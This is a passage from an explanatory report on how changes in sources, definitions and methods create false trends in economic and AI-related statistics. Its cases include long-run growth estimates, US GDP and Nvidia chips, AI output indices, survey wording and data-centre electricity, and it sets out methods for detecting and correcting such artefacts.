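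The population figures are weaker still. Most come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Maddison used extensively for the years before 1500. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows that many of the atlas's early entries are guesses. The atlas gives 35% of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones also defended their world total for the year 1 by saying that it fitted the exponentially rising curve that everyone expected, so that total is not evidence that population followed such a curve.

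In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced some of the literature's earliest estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found little support for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and concluded that a one-off jump in growth around that time fits the evidence at least as well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends the acceleration view in the comments, accepts much of the criticism of the data. He thinks the population estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, enough to rule out any inference about growth before and after it.

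The table shows how much such an error matters. It uses round numbers close to the standard estimates, 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, at $400 per person. For any two periods, B is approximately ln(g₂/g₁)/ln(y₂/y₁), with y taken at the geometric midpoint of each period.

| Population in year 1 | Growth a year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth a year, 1–1500 | B from these two periods | B from the first period and 2000–2019 |
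|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | −0.08 | 0.54 |

An error of a factor of 1.5 is enough to change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down after the year 1. It does not affect the last column, because output has grown so much since antiquity that early errors are small in comparison. The data are therefore good enough to show that B is positive on average over 12,000 years, but not whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps.

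Roodman's reply, in the discussion of Garfinkel's post, relies on that average. He argues that Garfinkel mainly tested whether B equals 1, although any positive value leads to infinite output. He also objects that Garfinkel compared models without specifying how random errors behave, and so had no rigorous way to say which fitted better. Christiano adds that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks more like continuous acceleration than a series of constant rates. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the accelerating pattern.

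Roodman's tests point to jumps. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and the model underpredicted again in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 it has predicted too much growth. In the simple version of the model, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × g), where g is the growth rate, so reaching that point 28 years after 2019 implies growth of about 6.5% a year. Output actually grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period.

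Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes, though he notes that this would not rule out another, even faster episode. But the 2047 date comes from the smooth model, and the data before 1500 are too poor to support that model over the alternatives.

### Purchasing power and China's weight in the world

Statisticians need a common currency to add up the output of different countries. They usually convert with purchasing power parities, the exchange rates at which a dollar would buy the same amount of goods everywhere. These rates are estimated from international price surveys. Gapminder, which compiles development statistics, took each country's relative income in 2005 from one such survey and used national growth rates to extend it to other years. Switching to a new survey therefore rescales a country's entire history, which can change estimated world growth by altering the country's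 weight in the total.

China first took part in these surveys in the 2005 round, published in 2007. The results lowered its measured output by about 40%, because Chinese prices were higher than older estimates had assumed. The International Monetary Fund then cut China's share of world output from 15.8% to 10.9% and its estimate of world growth in 2007 from 5.2% to 4.7%. China was growing about 7 percentage points faster than the rest of the world, so the 4.9-point cut in its share accounts for about 0.34 points (0.049 × 7) of the 0.5-point reduction in world growth. Much of the remainder probably came from India, whose measured output fell by a similar proportion. Joining the old estimates for earlier years to the new one for 2007 would therefore show a false slowdown in world growth.

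A revision of this size can also produce implausible estimates for earlier periods. If a country's income per head in 1820 is estimated at $600, a 40% cut lowers it to $360, below Maddison's subsistence level. After a later survey, in 2011, Bolt and other researchers on the Maddison Project, which continues his work, tested several ways of projecting output backwards. They concluded that Maddison's original 1990 benchmark still gave the most plausible results. The project's database is among the sources for Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025), so the choice of benchmark affects figures seen by many readers who never see that choice discussed.

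Roodman's model is much less sensitive. His series is in 1990 dollars, so the 2005 survey does not affect it directly. Even if recent world growth were a tenth lower, as in the IMF's revision, the estimate of B in the last column of the table would fall only from 0.54 to 0.53.

### One Nvidia chip in US GDP

Estimates of AI's share of US economic growth in 2025 range from 92% to zero, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Most of the disagreement is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) equals domestic spending plus exports minus imports, and about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, much of it made in Asia. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports an estimate by three Federal Reserve economists that AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter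 of 2025, while net imports of computing equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14.

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that this subtraction removes American output as well as foreign output. In its example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip it designed in the United States. Nvidia then sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers, and an American data centre buys the finished product for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, and foreign firms have added $20,000.

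| | What GDP should include | What GDP does include |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic spending | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

The import is recorded correctly, since the server came from abroad at that price. The error is the missing export, and it would occur wherever the server ended up. If a data centre in France bought it, the server would add nothing to US spending or imports, and US GDP would still omit Nvidia's $30,000.

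Epoch AI checked each category of US exports that might include Nvidia's margin on its chips and found it in none of them. Goods exports exclude it because they come from customs records, and the chips never cross the US border on their way from Nvidia to the server maker. Exports of intellectual property require a foreign buyer to pay for a design or licence, but here Nvidia pays the manufacturer. Merchanting covers goods that a firm buys and resells abroad unchanged, whereas Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon and has them packaged into chips before sale. Taiwan also excludes Nvidia's margin from its GDP, so the margin is missing from world GDP too.

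BEA told Epoch AI that it has no data on sales of goods that stay outside the country, because customs documents do not cover them. International guidelines already called for counting these sales as exports, but BEA had decided against changing its core accounts, both because it lacked data and because of objections that counting foreign production as US exports would hinder efforts to promote American manufacturing. New guidelines issued in 2025 make the recommendation more explicit. BEA took five years to implement the previous set.

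BEA's reply supports Epoch AI's account of the mechanism but not its estimate of the size. Epoch AI used Nvidia's operating income booked in the United States, which averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025, as a proxy for the missing value. A constant gap of $120 billion a year would make a $31 trillion economy look 0.4% too small without affecting its growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that growth was understated by 0.3 percentage points over the past year, which would require the gap to have widened by about $93 billion. The result is a steady drift in measured GDP, although BEA has not changed its method.

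The estimate for recent quarters is plausible but approximate. Some chips may enter the country at cost, in which case Nvidia's margin is already in GDP, but the proxy also leaves out Nvidia's US expenses for coordinating production. Epoch AI's projection that the understatement will approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028 is much weaker, because it extrapolates the exponential growth of one company's profits. In today's economy, an understatement that large would require the missing profits to rise by more than $500 billion a year.

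Gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same output by adding up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's profits. In theory GDI should equal GDP, and it would be higher if Nvidia were the only problem, but it was 0.9% lower in the first quarter of 2026. Other errors are evidently larger than the Nvidia gap, and correcting that gap alone could move the level of GDP further from GDI. The growth figures are also provisional. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions, starting on 30 September, to every quarter from the beginning of 2021 to the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI published its comparison in August, using the unrevised figures.

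Other analysts have found different gaps. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimated from 2025 data that GDP would be about 0.4% higher if it fully captured the capital spending of five large technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added about $160 billion to US output, of which official statistics recorded $45 billion. These estimates use different methods and may overlap, so adding them could count the same output twice.

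### The same kind of output in Israel

Israel does count goods that its companies design at home and make and sell abroad, which shows what a change in the US accounts might look like. Nvidia bought the Israeli firm Mellanox, which makes data-centre networking equipment, and kept it as a separate accounting unit. According to *הנתונים מראים*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, exports that never cross Israel's border rose from 1.7% of GDP in 2023 to 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Economists attribute most of them to Nvidia. Israel's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025 with this output included and by 2.1% without it.

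The statistics office now publishes both figures, and economists disagree about which is more informative. In Globes' *הכלכלה הישראלית שוב מהמרת על ענקית טכנולוגיה אחת*, Benjamin Bental says it makes sense to include the output, as a return on Israeli knowledge and initiative, but that the output does not reflect the employment or productivity of Israeli workers. Yonatan Katz, a strategist at an investment firm, says the output isn't really Israel's growth. He also points out that including it lowers the ratio of public debt to GDP from about 74% to the official 70% or so.

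Other countries with one dominant company or industry publish similar pairs of figures. According to Globes' *ישראל לא לבד*, Denmark has reported output with and without its pharmaceutical industry since 2023. Ireland publishes an adjusted measure of national income that is 45% lower than its GDP, mainly because foreign companies hold intellectual property there.

An analyst projecting tax revenue from chip designers or the total value of AI hardware needs the figure that includes production abroad. The narrower figure is better for finding signs that AI is making domestic workers more productive. Comparing the US and Israeli growth rates without adjustment mixes the two measures.

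### AI output growing by over 2,000% a year

Nvidia's profits alter measured US growth by tenths of a percentage point. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, treats AI as a separate industry and estimates that its quality-adjusted production grew by 2,271% in 2025.

One estimate of spending on AI computing starts with the electricity that AI data centres in the United States use and converts it into hours of work by each type of chip. Multiplying those hours by rental prices gives $219 billion for 2025. Because data on how companies divide this computing are scarce, the estimate assumes that half goes to inference and half to training and research.

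They then adjusted each half for quality. For inference, they tracked the cheapest model in each tier of benchmark performance. Its price per token fell about 35-fold a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer fell 16-fold a year. For training, they used an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year.

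| Measure | Growth in 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 142% | 2.4 |
| Raw computing (H100-equivalents) | 214% | 3.1 |
| Training output, quality-adjusted | 788% | 8.9 |
| Inference output, quality-adjusted | 3,754% | 38.5 |
| AI production, quality-adjusted | 2,271% | 23.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, growth in spending accounts for 28% of the growth in AI production, and the price adjustments account for the other 72%. When AI production is compared with raw computing instead of spending, adjustments for better models and algorithms account for 64% of its growth.

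Korinek and McKelvey's method of combining the two halves also raises the total. Their multiple of 23.7 is the simple average of 8.9 and 38.5, which makes it a Laspeyres index with equal weights. Because spending is split equally in both years, the Paasche index is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers, 14.4. The Fisher index, which BEA uses for US GDP, would be 18.5, or growth of about 1,750%.

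The inference deflator matters more. The next table applies several published rates of price decline to Korinek and McKelvey's growth in spending.

| Deflator for inference | Price fall a year | Growth in inference output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model index | 1.07-fold | 160% |
| Zhu, hedonic index | 1.7-fold | 310% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 1,100–2,300% |
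| Korinek and McKelvey, cheapest model in each tier | 16-fold | 3,754% |

The estimate in the last row, like other cheapest-model estimates, assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people may use more powerful models than they need for simple tasks, and that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain.

Even the spending figure is partly constructed, because Korinek and McKelvey held the rental price of each type of chip constant over time. Their series therefore shows what the computing would have cost at fixed prices. If rents for a given chip fell by 20% a year, spending grew by about 94% in 2025 instead of 142%. Their alternative method, which uses chip sales and covers the whole world, gives growth of 166%.

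They also calculate an "AI GDP", which includes the profit margins of AI services and subtracts inputs such as electricity and labour. It was $251 billion in 2025 at current prices but $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. The second figure values 2025 AI services at the much higher prices of 2023. As with chained dollars for computers, analysts should not use it to calculate a share of US GDP.

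Most AI services are inputs to other products, and Korinek and McKelvey do not think errors in measuring AI are yet large enough to change headline growth materially. As an upper bound, they calculate that US growth in 2025 would have been four percentage points higher if every quality improvement had passed directly into final output. Their figures for spending and raw computing are a better guide to the industry's growth than the 2,271% figure, which is how fast AI output would grow if customers paid for benchmark performance.

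### The Census question on AI use

Adoption statistics don't rely on price data, but they depend on how survey questions are worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. It originally asked only about use in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share answering yes to the new question was about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026.

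Most of the jump in adoption from 10% to 18% came from the change in the question's wording, so a chart that joins the two questions overstates growth, showing an almost sixfold rise in less than three years. Multiplying the new figures by 10/18 (a ratio link) puts July 2026 at about 12% on the old question. Subtracting the 8-point difference instead gives 14%.

| Treatment of the join | July 2026 | Multiple of September 2023 | Growth a year |
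|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 22% | 5.9 | 88% |
| Subtract 8 points | 14% | 3.8 | 60% |
| Multiply by 10/18 | 12% | 3.3 | 52% |

The ratio link assumes firms using AI only outside production remain the same proportion of all AI users, while subtraction assumes they remain the same share of all firms. The published percentages are not enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth. Both methods also assume that actual adoption did not change between the last old reading and the first new one. Rounding adds further uncertainty. If "about 10%" and "about 18%" are each accurate to within half a point, the ratio link gives a result between 11% and 13%.

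The broader question also makes growth look faster after the join. The old measure rose by about 3 percentage points a year, and the new one has risen by about 6. Multiplying the new pace by 10/18 gives 3.3 points a year, which removes most of the apparent acceleration. Proportional growth in adoption has slowed from 58% a year on the old question to 35% on the new one, although the second rate is based on only eight months.

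### Data-centre electricity with and without cryptocurrency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has published global electricity totals with similar headlines but different coverage. Its report *Electricity 2024* put consumption by data centres, AI and cryptocurrency at about 460 terawatt-hours in 2022, of which cryptocurrency used about 110. In *Energy and AI*, published in 2025, the IEA estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, a total that excludes cryptocurrency mining.

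| Comparison | 2022 | 2024 | Change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline totals joined | 460 | 415 | −5% |
| Cryptocurrency removed from 2022 | 350 | 415 | +9% |
| 2022 estimated from the IEA's growth rate | 331 | 415 | +12% |

In the headline totals, data-centre electricity use appears to fall just as AI companies were building data centres faster. Removing cryptocurrency from the first total turns this apparent fall into a rise. The last row uses the IEA's estimate that data-centre consumption has grown by about 12% a year since 2017. The remaining difference between 350 and 331 terawatt-hours may come from revised methods or from slower-than-average growth in those two years.

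Neither total measures AI alone, since data centres also store files, stream video and run business software. If AI accounted for 10% of electricity consumption in 2022 and its use doubled by 2024 while everything else stayed the same, the total would rise by only 10%. To work out how fast AI's electricity use is growing, a forecaster therefore has to estimate AI's share in each year.

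## How to detect a measurement artefact

The IEA's electricity total appears to fall between 2022 and 2024 because the IEA dropped cryptocurrency from it. An analyst who doesn't know this could mistake the change for a real decline. A published series is the sum of the true movement and a measurement term, and no calculation on the series alone can separate them, so detecting an artefact always requires outside information. The checks below are ordered by effort, from reading the documentation to recalculating good data with a bad method.

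### List the changes before looking at the chart

The first step is to list every change of source, unit, definition and method, with its date and the expected direction and size of its effect. It is best to do this before plotting the series, because a search that starts from a bend in the chart will usually turn up some change nearby, whether or not it caused the bend.

Each entry needs the date of publication and the first period affected. If a publisher recalculates the whole history by a new method, the new vintage contains no join between methods, and a false step appears only when someone combines it with an older download. If the publisher applies the new method only from a certain period onwards, every later vintage contains the join.

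Much of the information about changes in method is in footnotes. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, collected Canadian output and employment data as they stood in each quarter from 1976 to 2009. He explains in the notes that the output figures were for gross national expenditure before 1986 and for GDP afterwards, that vintages from the third quarter of 2003 onwards use chain weights, and that the statistics agency updates the seasonal adjustment of employment every January. A series that joins an output figure published in 1985 to one published in 2005 would therefore span two changes of method.

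Publishers sometimes change a measure without announcing it, so the method may have changed even if no changes are listed. AI Impacts, for example, found benchmarks that had changed but kept their names.

### Compare the dates with the bends

A bend that coincides with a listed change may be an artefact, but chance matches are common. Suppose a twenty-year series has four listed changes, well spread out. If an analyst counts any bend within a year before or after a change as a match, those periods cover eight of the twenty years, so a bend at a random date has a 40% chance of matching a change.

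The size of a movement is better evidence of an artefact than its date alone. A change of unit that multiplies every figure by eight should produce a step of 0.90 orders of magnitude, with the same slope before and after. A step of 0.88 at the right date is hard to explain otherwise, but a step of 0.3 means that something else happened too. A re-weighting should change the slope instead, and the analyst can often calculate by how much.

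A change in trend can be real even when it coincides with a change in measure. Nordhaus's computing series switches measures in about 1944, just when growth speeds up, but the switch did not cause the acceleration.

### Statistical tests for breaks

Researchers often use a statistical test to decide whether a bend is more than random variation. The simplest is the Chow test, which needs a date chosen in advance. Let Dₜ be 0 up to the date T₁ and 1 afterwards. The regression is

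yₜ = a + bt + Dₜ[c + d(t − T₁)] + eₜ,

where c is the jump at the break, d is the change in slope and e is the error. The null hypothesis is that c and d are both zero, so that one straight line fits the whole series. The test compares the sum of squared errors from one line (SSE₀) with the sum from two separate lines (SSE₁):

F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/2] / [SSE₁/(n − 4)],

where n is the number of observations. The 2 is the number of coefficients that may change, and the 4 is the total number in the regression.

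Suppose the ten-value series with the change of unit also had small random errors, so that fitting one line left a residual sum of squares of 0.57 and fitting two lines left 0.06. F would then be (0.51/2)/(0.06/6), or 25.5. With independent, normally distributed errors, values above 5.1 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so the test clearly detects the break. But the result would be the same if chips had really become eight times faster that year, because F is calculated only from the published values and the date of the break.

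When the date is unknown, the Andrews test calculates the statistic for every possible date in the middle of the series and takes the largest. The null hypothesis is still that no coefficient changes. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture notes, recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the observations, because a line fitted to a few values at either end is unreliable. The largest of many statistics is likely to be high even when there is no break, so the threshold must be higher too. For a regression with seven coefficients, the 1% threshold is 26.7, compared with 18.5 when the date is known. (These thresholds are for the Wald statistic, a relative of F that can allow for errors of unequal size.)

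An analyst who picks a break date from a chart has searched the series by eye, but a Chow test uses the lower threshold meant for a date chosen without a search. The result will therefore be significant far too often. Taking the date from a list compiled beforehand avoids this problem.

The Bai-Perron method extends the search to several breaks. It chooses the break dates that minimise the sum of squared errors, and tests whether that number of breaks fits significantly better than none, or than one fewer. A sequential version finds one break, splits the series there and tests each part again. Adding breaks always improves the fit, so a short series can easily end up with more breaks than its data can support.

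#### Why short and persistent series give false breaks

The usual thresholds for break tests are accurate only for long series. Hansen tests for a break in a forecasting equation for US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and gets a statistic of 27. Under the standard theory, a statistic that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). He then runs a bootstrap, simulating many series with no break and counting how often they give a statistic at least as large. They do so 10.6% of the time, so the evidence for a break mostly disappears. His series covers about fifty years, while Epoch AI's series on chip performance per dollar covers only 12 quarters.

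The estimated date can be just as uncertain. For the same equation, one method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982 and another gives 1981 to 2011. A thirty-year interval would include the date of almost any change on an analyst's list.

Most tests also need adjusting for autocorrelation, where errors carry over from one period to the next, because a persistent run of high values then looks like a new level. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.6 that fades steadily with distance, the true standard error of a difference between two averages in a long series is about twice what the formula for independent errors gives. A test that should find a false break 5% of the time will then find one about 33% of the time. Corrections exist, but they have to estimate the correlation from the data, which is difficult with ten or twenty values. Hansen's bootstrap requires errors without autocorrelation,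 and he notes that researchers have not investigated the alternative well.

Tests for structural breaks can give very different results, as the debate about US productivity in the 1990s shows. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied tests for breaks at unknown dates to labour productivity in manufacturing. According to van Norden's review, Hansen found a break around 1994 in some series and around 1997 in others. Van Norden also cites Fair, who argued that late 1995 was just a low point in the business cycle, and Maury and Pluyard, who found weak evidence of a 1995 break in output per hour but none in output per head.

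A test that finds no break does not rule out an artefact. Tests for sudden breaks are unlikely to detect a slow drift, such as the growing omission of Nvidia's margins from US GDP, or a break near the end of a series, where forecasters most need to find one. Andrews later developed a test for breaks in the last few observations, which van Norden used for the Canadian data, but like the others it cannot identify the cause.

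### Compare vintages

If a movement appears in one vintage of a series and not in another covering the same period, the publisher's revisions created or removed it. To check, the analyst ends both vintages on the same date and fits the same trend to each. A newer vintage usually contains both revised old values and additional new ones, so comparing the full vintages would mix the effects of the two.

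Van Norden ran break tests on the Canadian data as they stood at successive dates, to see what a researcher would have concluded at the time. The evidence for a decline in productivity growth since 1990 was mixed, and the conclusion varied considerably from year to year as the agency revised the data and added new observations.

He gives a more striking example from the United States, where a model by Kahn and Rich estimates the probability that productivity is in a period of slow growth. In September 2006, the model put that probability at well under 10% for the first quarter of that year. By December 2008, its estimate for the same quarter was well over 95%, and fifteen months later it was under 60%. A forecaster using any one of these estimates would have had no sign of how unstable it was.

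Comparing vintages, the versions of a series published at different dates, can't detect an error that they all share. When two vintages differ, the comparison also doesn't show which is closer to the truth, though revisions often improve a series. The method requires old copies, which many publishers of AI data overwrite, so forecasters should save a dated copy of each download.

### Compare independent sources

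Two sources that measure the same quantity can reveal an artefact that neither reveals alone. If series A and B both follow the true value x, then on a logarithmic scale

y_A − y_B = (x + m_A) − (x + m_B) = m_A − m_B.

If two sources cover the same thing, subtracting one series from the other cancels the true movement, however large or irregular, and leaves only the differences in measurement. A step in the difference is therefore much easier to see than a step in either series, and it shows that the measurement of at least one of them changed. A third source, or the list of changes, may show which.

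Summers (1981) describes a disagreement between two surveys of American employment. In the household survey, the unemployment rate rose sharply to 7.6% in May 1981, fell to 7.0% by July and rose again to 7.2% in August, while employment peaked in May. The survey of employers showed almost no change in employment for six months. Many people suspected that at least some of the movements in unemployment were spurious. But part of the disagreement could have been real, because the surveys cover slightly different things. The household survey counts people with work, while the employer survey counts jobs on payrolls.

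A comparison between two sources should cover levels as well as growth rates. Comparing only growth rates would have missed the apparently mislabelled axis that AI Impacts found in Nordhaus's chart. Checking levels in a single year can also miss a problem, because two sources sometimes agree in that year and then diverge.

Agreement between sources is only informative if they are independent, because comparing them won't reveal an error in an input they share. Zhu compared the capability scale behind his AI price index with two others. The scale's rank correlation with Epoch AI's capability index is 0.93 across 504 models, but both use many of the same benchmark scores. Its rank correlation with LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, is 0.70 across 69 models. The LMArena correlation is lower but is better evidence, because LMArena shares no data with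 Zhu's scale.

Checking individual disagreements between sources can also help detect artefacts. Zhu examined the twenty largest price differences between the main source and a second one. Most came from resellers that set their own prices, but five came from outdated listings of models no longer on sale.

### Recompute on a constant sample

When the coverage of a series changes, the analyst can recalculate the trend using only the items that both the old and the new rules include. Suppose a survey of 1,000 small firms finds that 10% use AI. The next year it adds 250 large firms, of which 40% use AI, and the overall share rises to 16%. The share among the original 1,000 firms is still 10%, so the whole increase comes from adding the large firms.

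Recalculating the trend on a constant sample separates changes within the sample from changes in its membership, but not all changes in membership are artefacts. New products often bring the real improvement in a market, as they did with computer chips. Items that stay in a sample for years may also be unusual, because unsuccessful ones disappear. If the trend disappears on a constant sample, the analyst still has to find out whether the new items had just come onto the market or already existed and were only added to the data later.

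### Rebuild the later data by the earlier method

Poor historical data often can't be improved because the necessary information no longer exists. In *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data* (1986), the economist Christina Romer instead degraded good modern data to the quality of the historical data.

Her subject was the belief that the American economy had become much more stable after the Second World War. The standard unemployment figures fluctuated far more in 1900–1930 than after 1948. But the modern figures come from a regular survey, whereas the economist Stanley Lebergott had pieced together the older ones from a census taken every ten years. To estimate the labour force between censuses, he drew a straight line between the participation rates of each group of the population and multiplied by annual population figures. For employment in several large industries he used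 output:

log employment = its trend between censuses + (log output − its trend between censuses).

This assumes that if output is 4% below trend, employment is too. Lebergott then subtracted employment from the labour force to get unemployment.

Romer suspected two faults in Lebergott's method. Firms tend to keep some workers they don't need in a recession, so employment usually falls less than output. Some people also stop looking for work, so the labour force shrinks. The method leaves out both effects. Because unemployment is the small difference between the labour force and employment, a modest error in either one produces a proportionally much larger error in unemployment.

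A hypothetical economy has a labour force of 100 and employment of 95, with half of those jobs in industries where the statistician estimates employment from output. In a recession, output in those industries falls 4% below trend. The old method lowers its employment estimate by 1.9, to 93.1, which gives an unemployment rate of 6.9%. But firms cut only 70% as many jobs as the method assumes, and 0.2 people leave the labour force, so the true rate is 6.1%. The old method therefore shows unemployment rising by 1.9 percentage points when it actually rose by 1.1.

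To measure the effect in real data, Romer took the modern survey results and pretended to know only the values for occasional benchmark years. She filled in the rest by Lebergott's method, using the Federal Reserve's production indices to estimate employment in manufacturing, construction and trade, which together accounted for 47% of employment in 1972. She kept the true figures for all other sectors, so the rebuilt series would contain only errors she was reasonably sure Lebergott had made. Because the result might depend on which years served as benchmarks, she built five versions, starting in 1948, 1949, 1950, 1951 and 1952.

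| Unemployment series | Standard deviation | Average rise or fall in a cycle | Standard deviation of yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebergott, 1900–1930 | 2.38 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Modern survey, 1948–1982 | 1.58 | 2.65 | 1.22 |
| Modern data rebuilt by the old method, five versions | 1.90–2.48 | 4.30–4.82 | 2.11–2.19 |

In the published series, the average swing between the low and high points of unemployment, measured in percentage points, is about a third smaller after the war. In the rebuilt data, the postwar swing is slightly larger than the one before 1930, so the old method alone can account for the apparent decline. Yearly movements are still smaller in the rebuilt series than in Lebergott's, but this decline is a little under half of the one in the published figures.

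Romer also tested eight other combinations of output measures on 1960–1980, and the result did not depend on which she used. They gave standard deviations between 1.87 and 2.09, compared with 1.34 for the actual series. She then replaced one estimated component at a time with its true value and found that errors in employment caused at least 70% of the exaggeration and errors in the labour force caused the rest.

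The rebuilt data show that the method exaggerates swings in the modern economy. Concluding that it also did so before 1930 requires assuming that firms and workers behaved in much the same way then. Romer had evidence of this for manufacturing from 1923 onwards, but almost none for construction and trade. She used the post-war relationship to adjust Lebergott's figures, which lowered the unemployment estimate for 1921 from 11.7% to 8.7% and raised the estimate for 1926 from 1.8% to 4.0%. She warns that these estimates are too rough for any purpose that depends on the exact values. The test also cannot detect errors in the original censuses or output data, which she took as correct.

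A companion study of industrial production, *Is the Stabilization of the Postwar Economy a Figment of the Data?* (Romer 1986), compared 1866–1914 with 1947–1982 in the same way. Less than half of the apparent stabilisation remained, because the early indices gave too much weight to materials and half-finished goods, which fluctuate more than other output. Romer's attempt to build better historical figures for gross national product was more controversial. De Long (1988) objected that those estimates were artificially smooth because they left out part of the true variation. Replacement methods therefore need the same test for artefacts as the originals.

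Forecasters can use Romer's approach on AI data wherever some records are much better than others. For example, they could take models whose developers published their training compute, estimate that compute from the number of chips and an assumed utilisation, and check whether the errors grow over time. If the errors do grow, the trend among models with only estimated values is suspect.

### Zhu's change of source in August 2026

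Zhu's index of AI inference prices shows how these checks work together. In the first version of the paper, the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 a year in natural logarithms between January 2025 and August 2026. The November version stops in July and reports 0.51. Comparing the two versions over the same months shows that dropping August, rather than any change in the data, accounts for the whole difference, because the November version still gives 0.73 when it includes August.

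These rates imply that the index fell by about 0.39 in August, or 32%, roughly nine times its average monthly fall before then. The list of changes was more useful than a break test, which would have helped little because August was the last observation. Zhu had taken all earlier prices from archived web pages but collected 385 of the 430 August rows from live pages.

| | July 2026 | August 2026 |
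|---|---|---|
| Listings in the index | 295 | 242 |
| Listings also priced in the other month | 9 | 9 |
| Listings priced in only one of the two months | 286 | 233 |

Between July and August, 97% of the old listings disappeared and 96% of the current ones were new. Most of this turnover came from how Zhu labels listings, not from changes in the market. The labels include the source, so a model already in the data counted as a new listing when it was taken from a live page. The new August rows covered 357 model identifiers, 210 of which were already in July's data under other labels.

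A hedonic index compares average prices at a given capability and doesn't need to match listings, so relabelling alone would not move it, but a different selection of listings would. Suppose four hosts sell one model for $1, $1, $2 and $4, and the new source includes only the two cheapest. The geometric average price falls from $1.68 to $1.00, a drop of 41%, although no host has changed its price.

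To hold the sample constant, Zhu ignored the labels and found 203 models with prices in both months. The median change in their lowest price was zero, and 72% had exactly the same price. This rules out a general round of price cuts, but not real progress. Existing models rarely change price in any month, and August could have brought better models at similar prices, as earlier months had. The near-complete change of listings is stronger evidence of an artefact, because it means the index was comparing two different samples. How much the quality-adjusted price changed in August is unknown.

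Zhu had also compared forty prices with their source pages and found no errors. All forty came from current pages in the most recent month, so the check did not cover the archived prices. Checking those as well could not have caught this problem, because every price can be correct even when the selection of listings has changed.

#### Overruling a rule fixed in advance

Before inspecting the August movement, Zhu set a rule for deciding whether to keep the month. The rule used release dates to separate new listings of new models from new listings of older models that had only just entered the data. It attributed 12% of the August movement to the older models, which met the condition for keeping the month, but Zhu dropped it.

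Researchers set such rules in advance so that they can't discard results they dislike, and a decision made after seeing the data deserves suspicion. Zhu's reason is that the rule's calculation fails when almost the whole sample changes. The calculation measures a group's share of the movement by removing that group from the data. Removing all the new listings leaves only 9 for August, and by this method the new listings account for −102% of the movement. Since the method gives that result for the whole group, its figure of 12% for part of the group can't be trusted either.

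The decision also made the paper's main result less dramatic, so a self-serving motive is less likely. It hardly affects the paper's claim that conventional methods miss most of the decline. A matched-model index misses about 86% of it when the series ends in July and 87% when it ends in August.

Zhu's disclosure lets readers judge the choice. The November version reports the outcome under the original rule, says the ruling was made after the August data had been inspected, lists it as a departure from the registered plan, and gives the results for both periods. The 95% intervals, 0.11 to 0.89 without August and 0.31 to 1.12 with it, overlap widely. The method of calculation also affects the rate. Fitting a line through all the months up to July, instead of comparing the first with the last, raises it from 0.51 to 0.58.

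Dropping the suspect August data was reasonable, but it doesn't measure the artefact. If archived copies of the same pages exist for August, calculating that month's index from them would show how far it falls when the source stays the same.

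## How to correct a series and report what remains uncertain

Zhu could drop August because it was the last month in the index. When a method changes mid-series, the analyst has to put the values before and after the change on a common basis. How to do that depends on what changed and which records survive.

| Artefact | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New unit or formula | Recompute every value in one unit | The original specifications or raw data |
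| New source or method | Link the two series where they overlap | At least one period measured both ways |
| Mixed price bases | Return to current money, then deflate again with one index | The deflator behind each figure |
| Method changes without overlap | Estimate the effect of each method in a regression | Enough values under each method |
| Old data beyond repair | Fit the trend to one regime only | Enough years since the last change |

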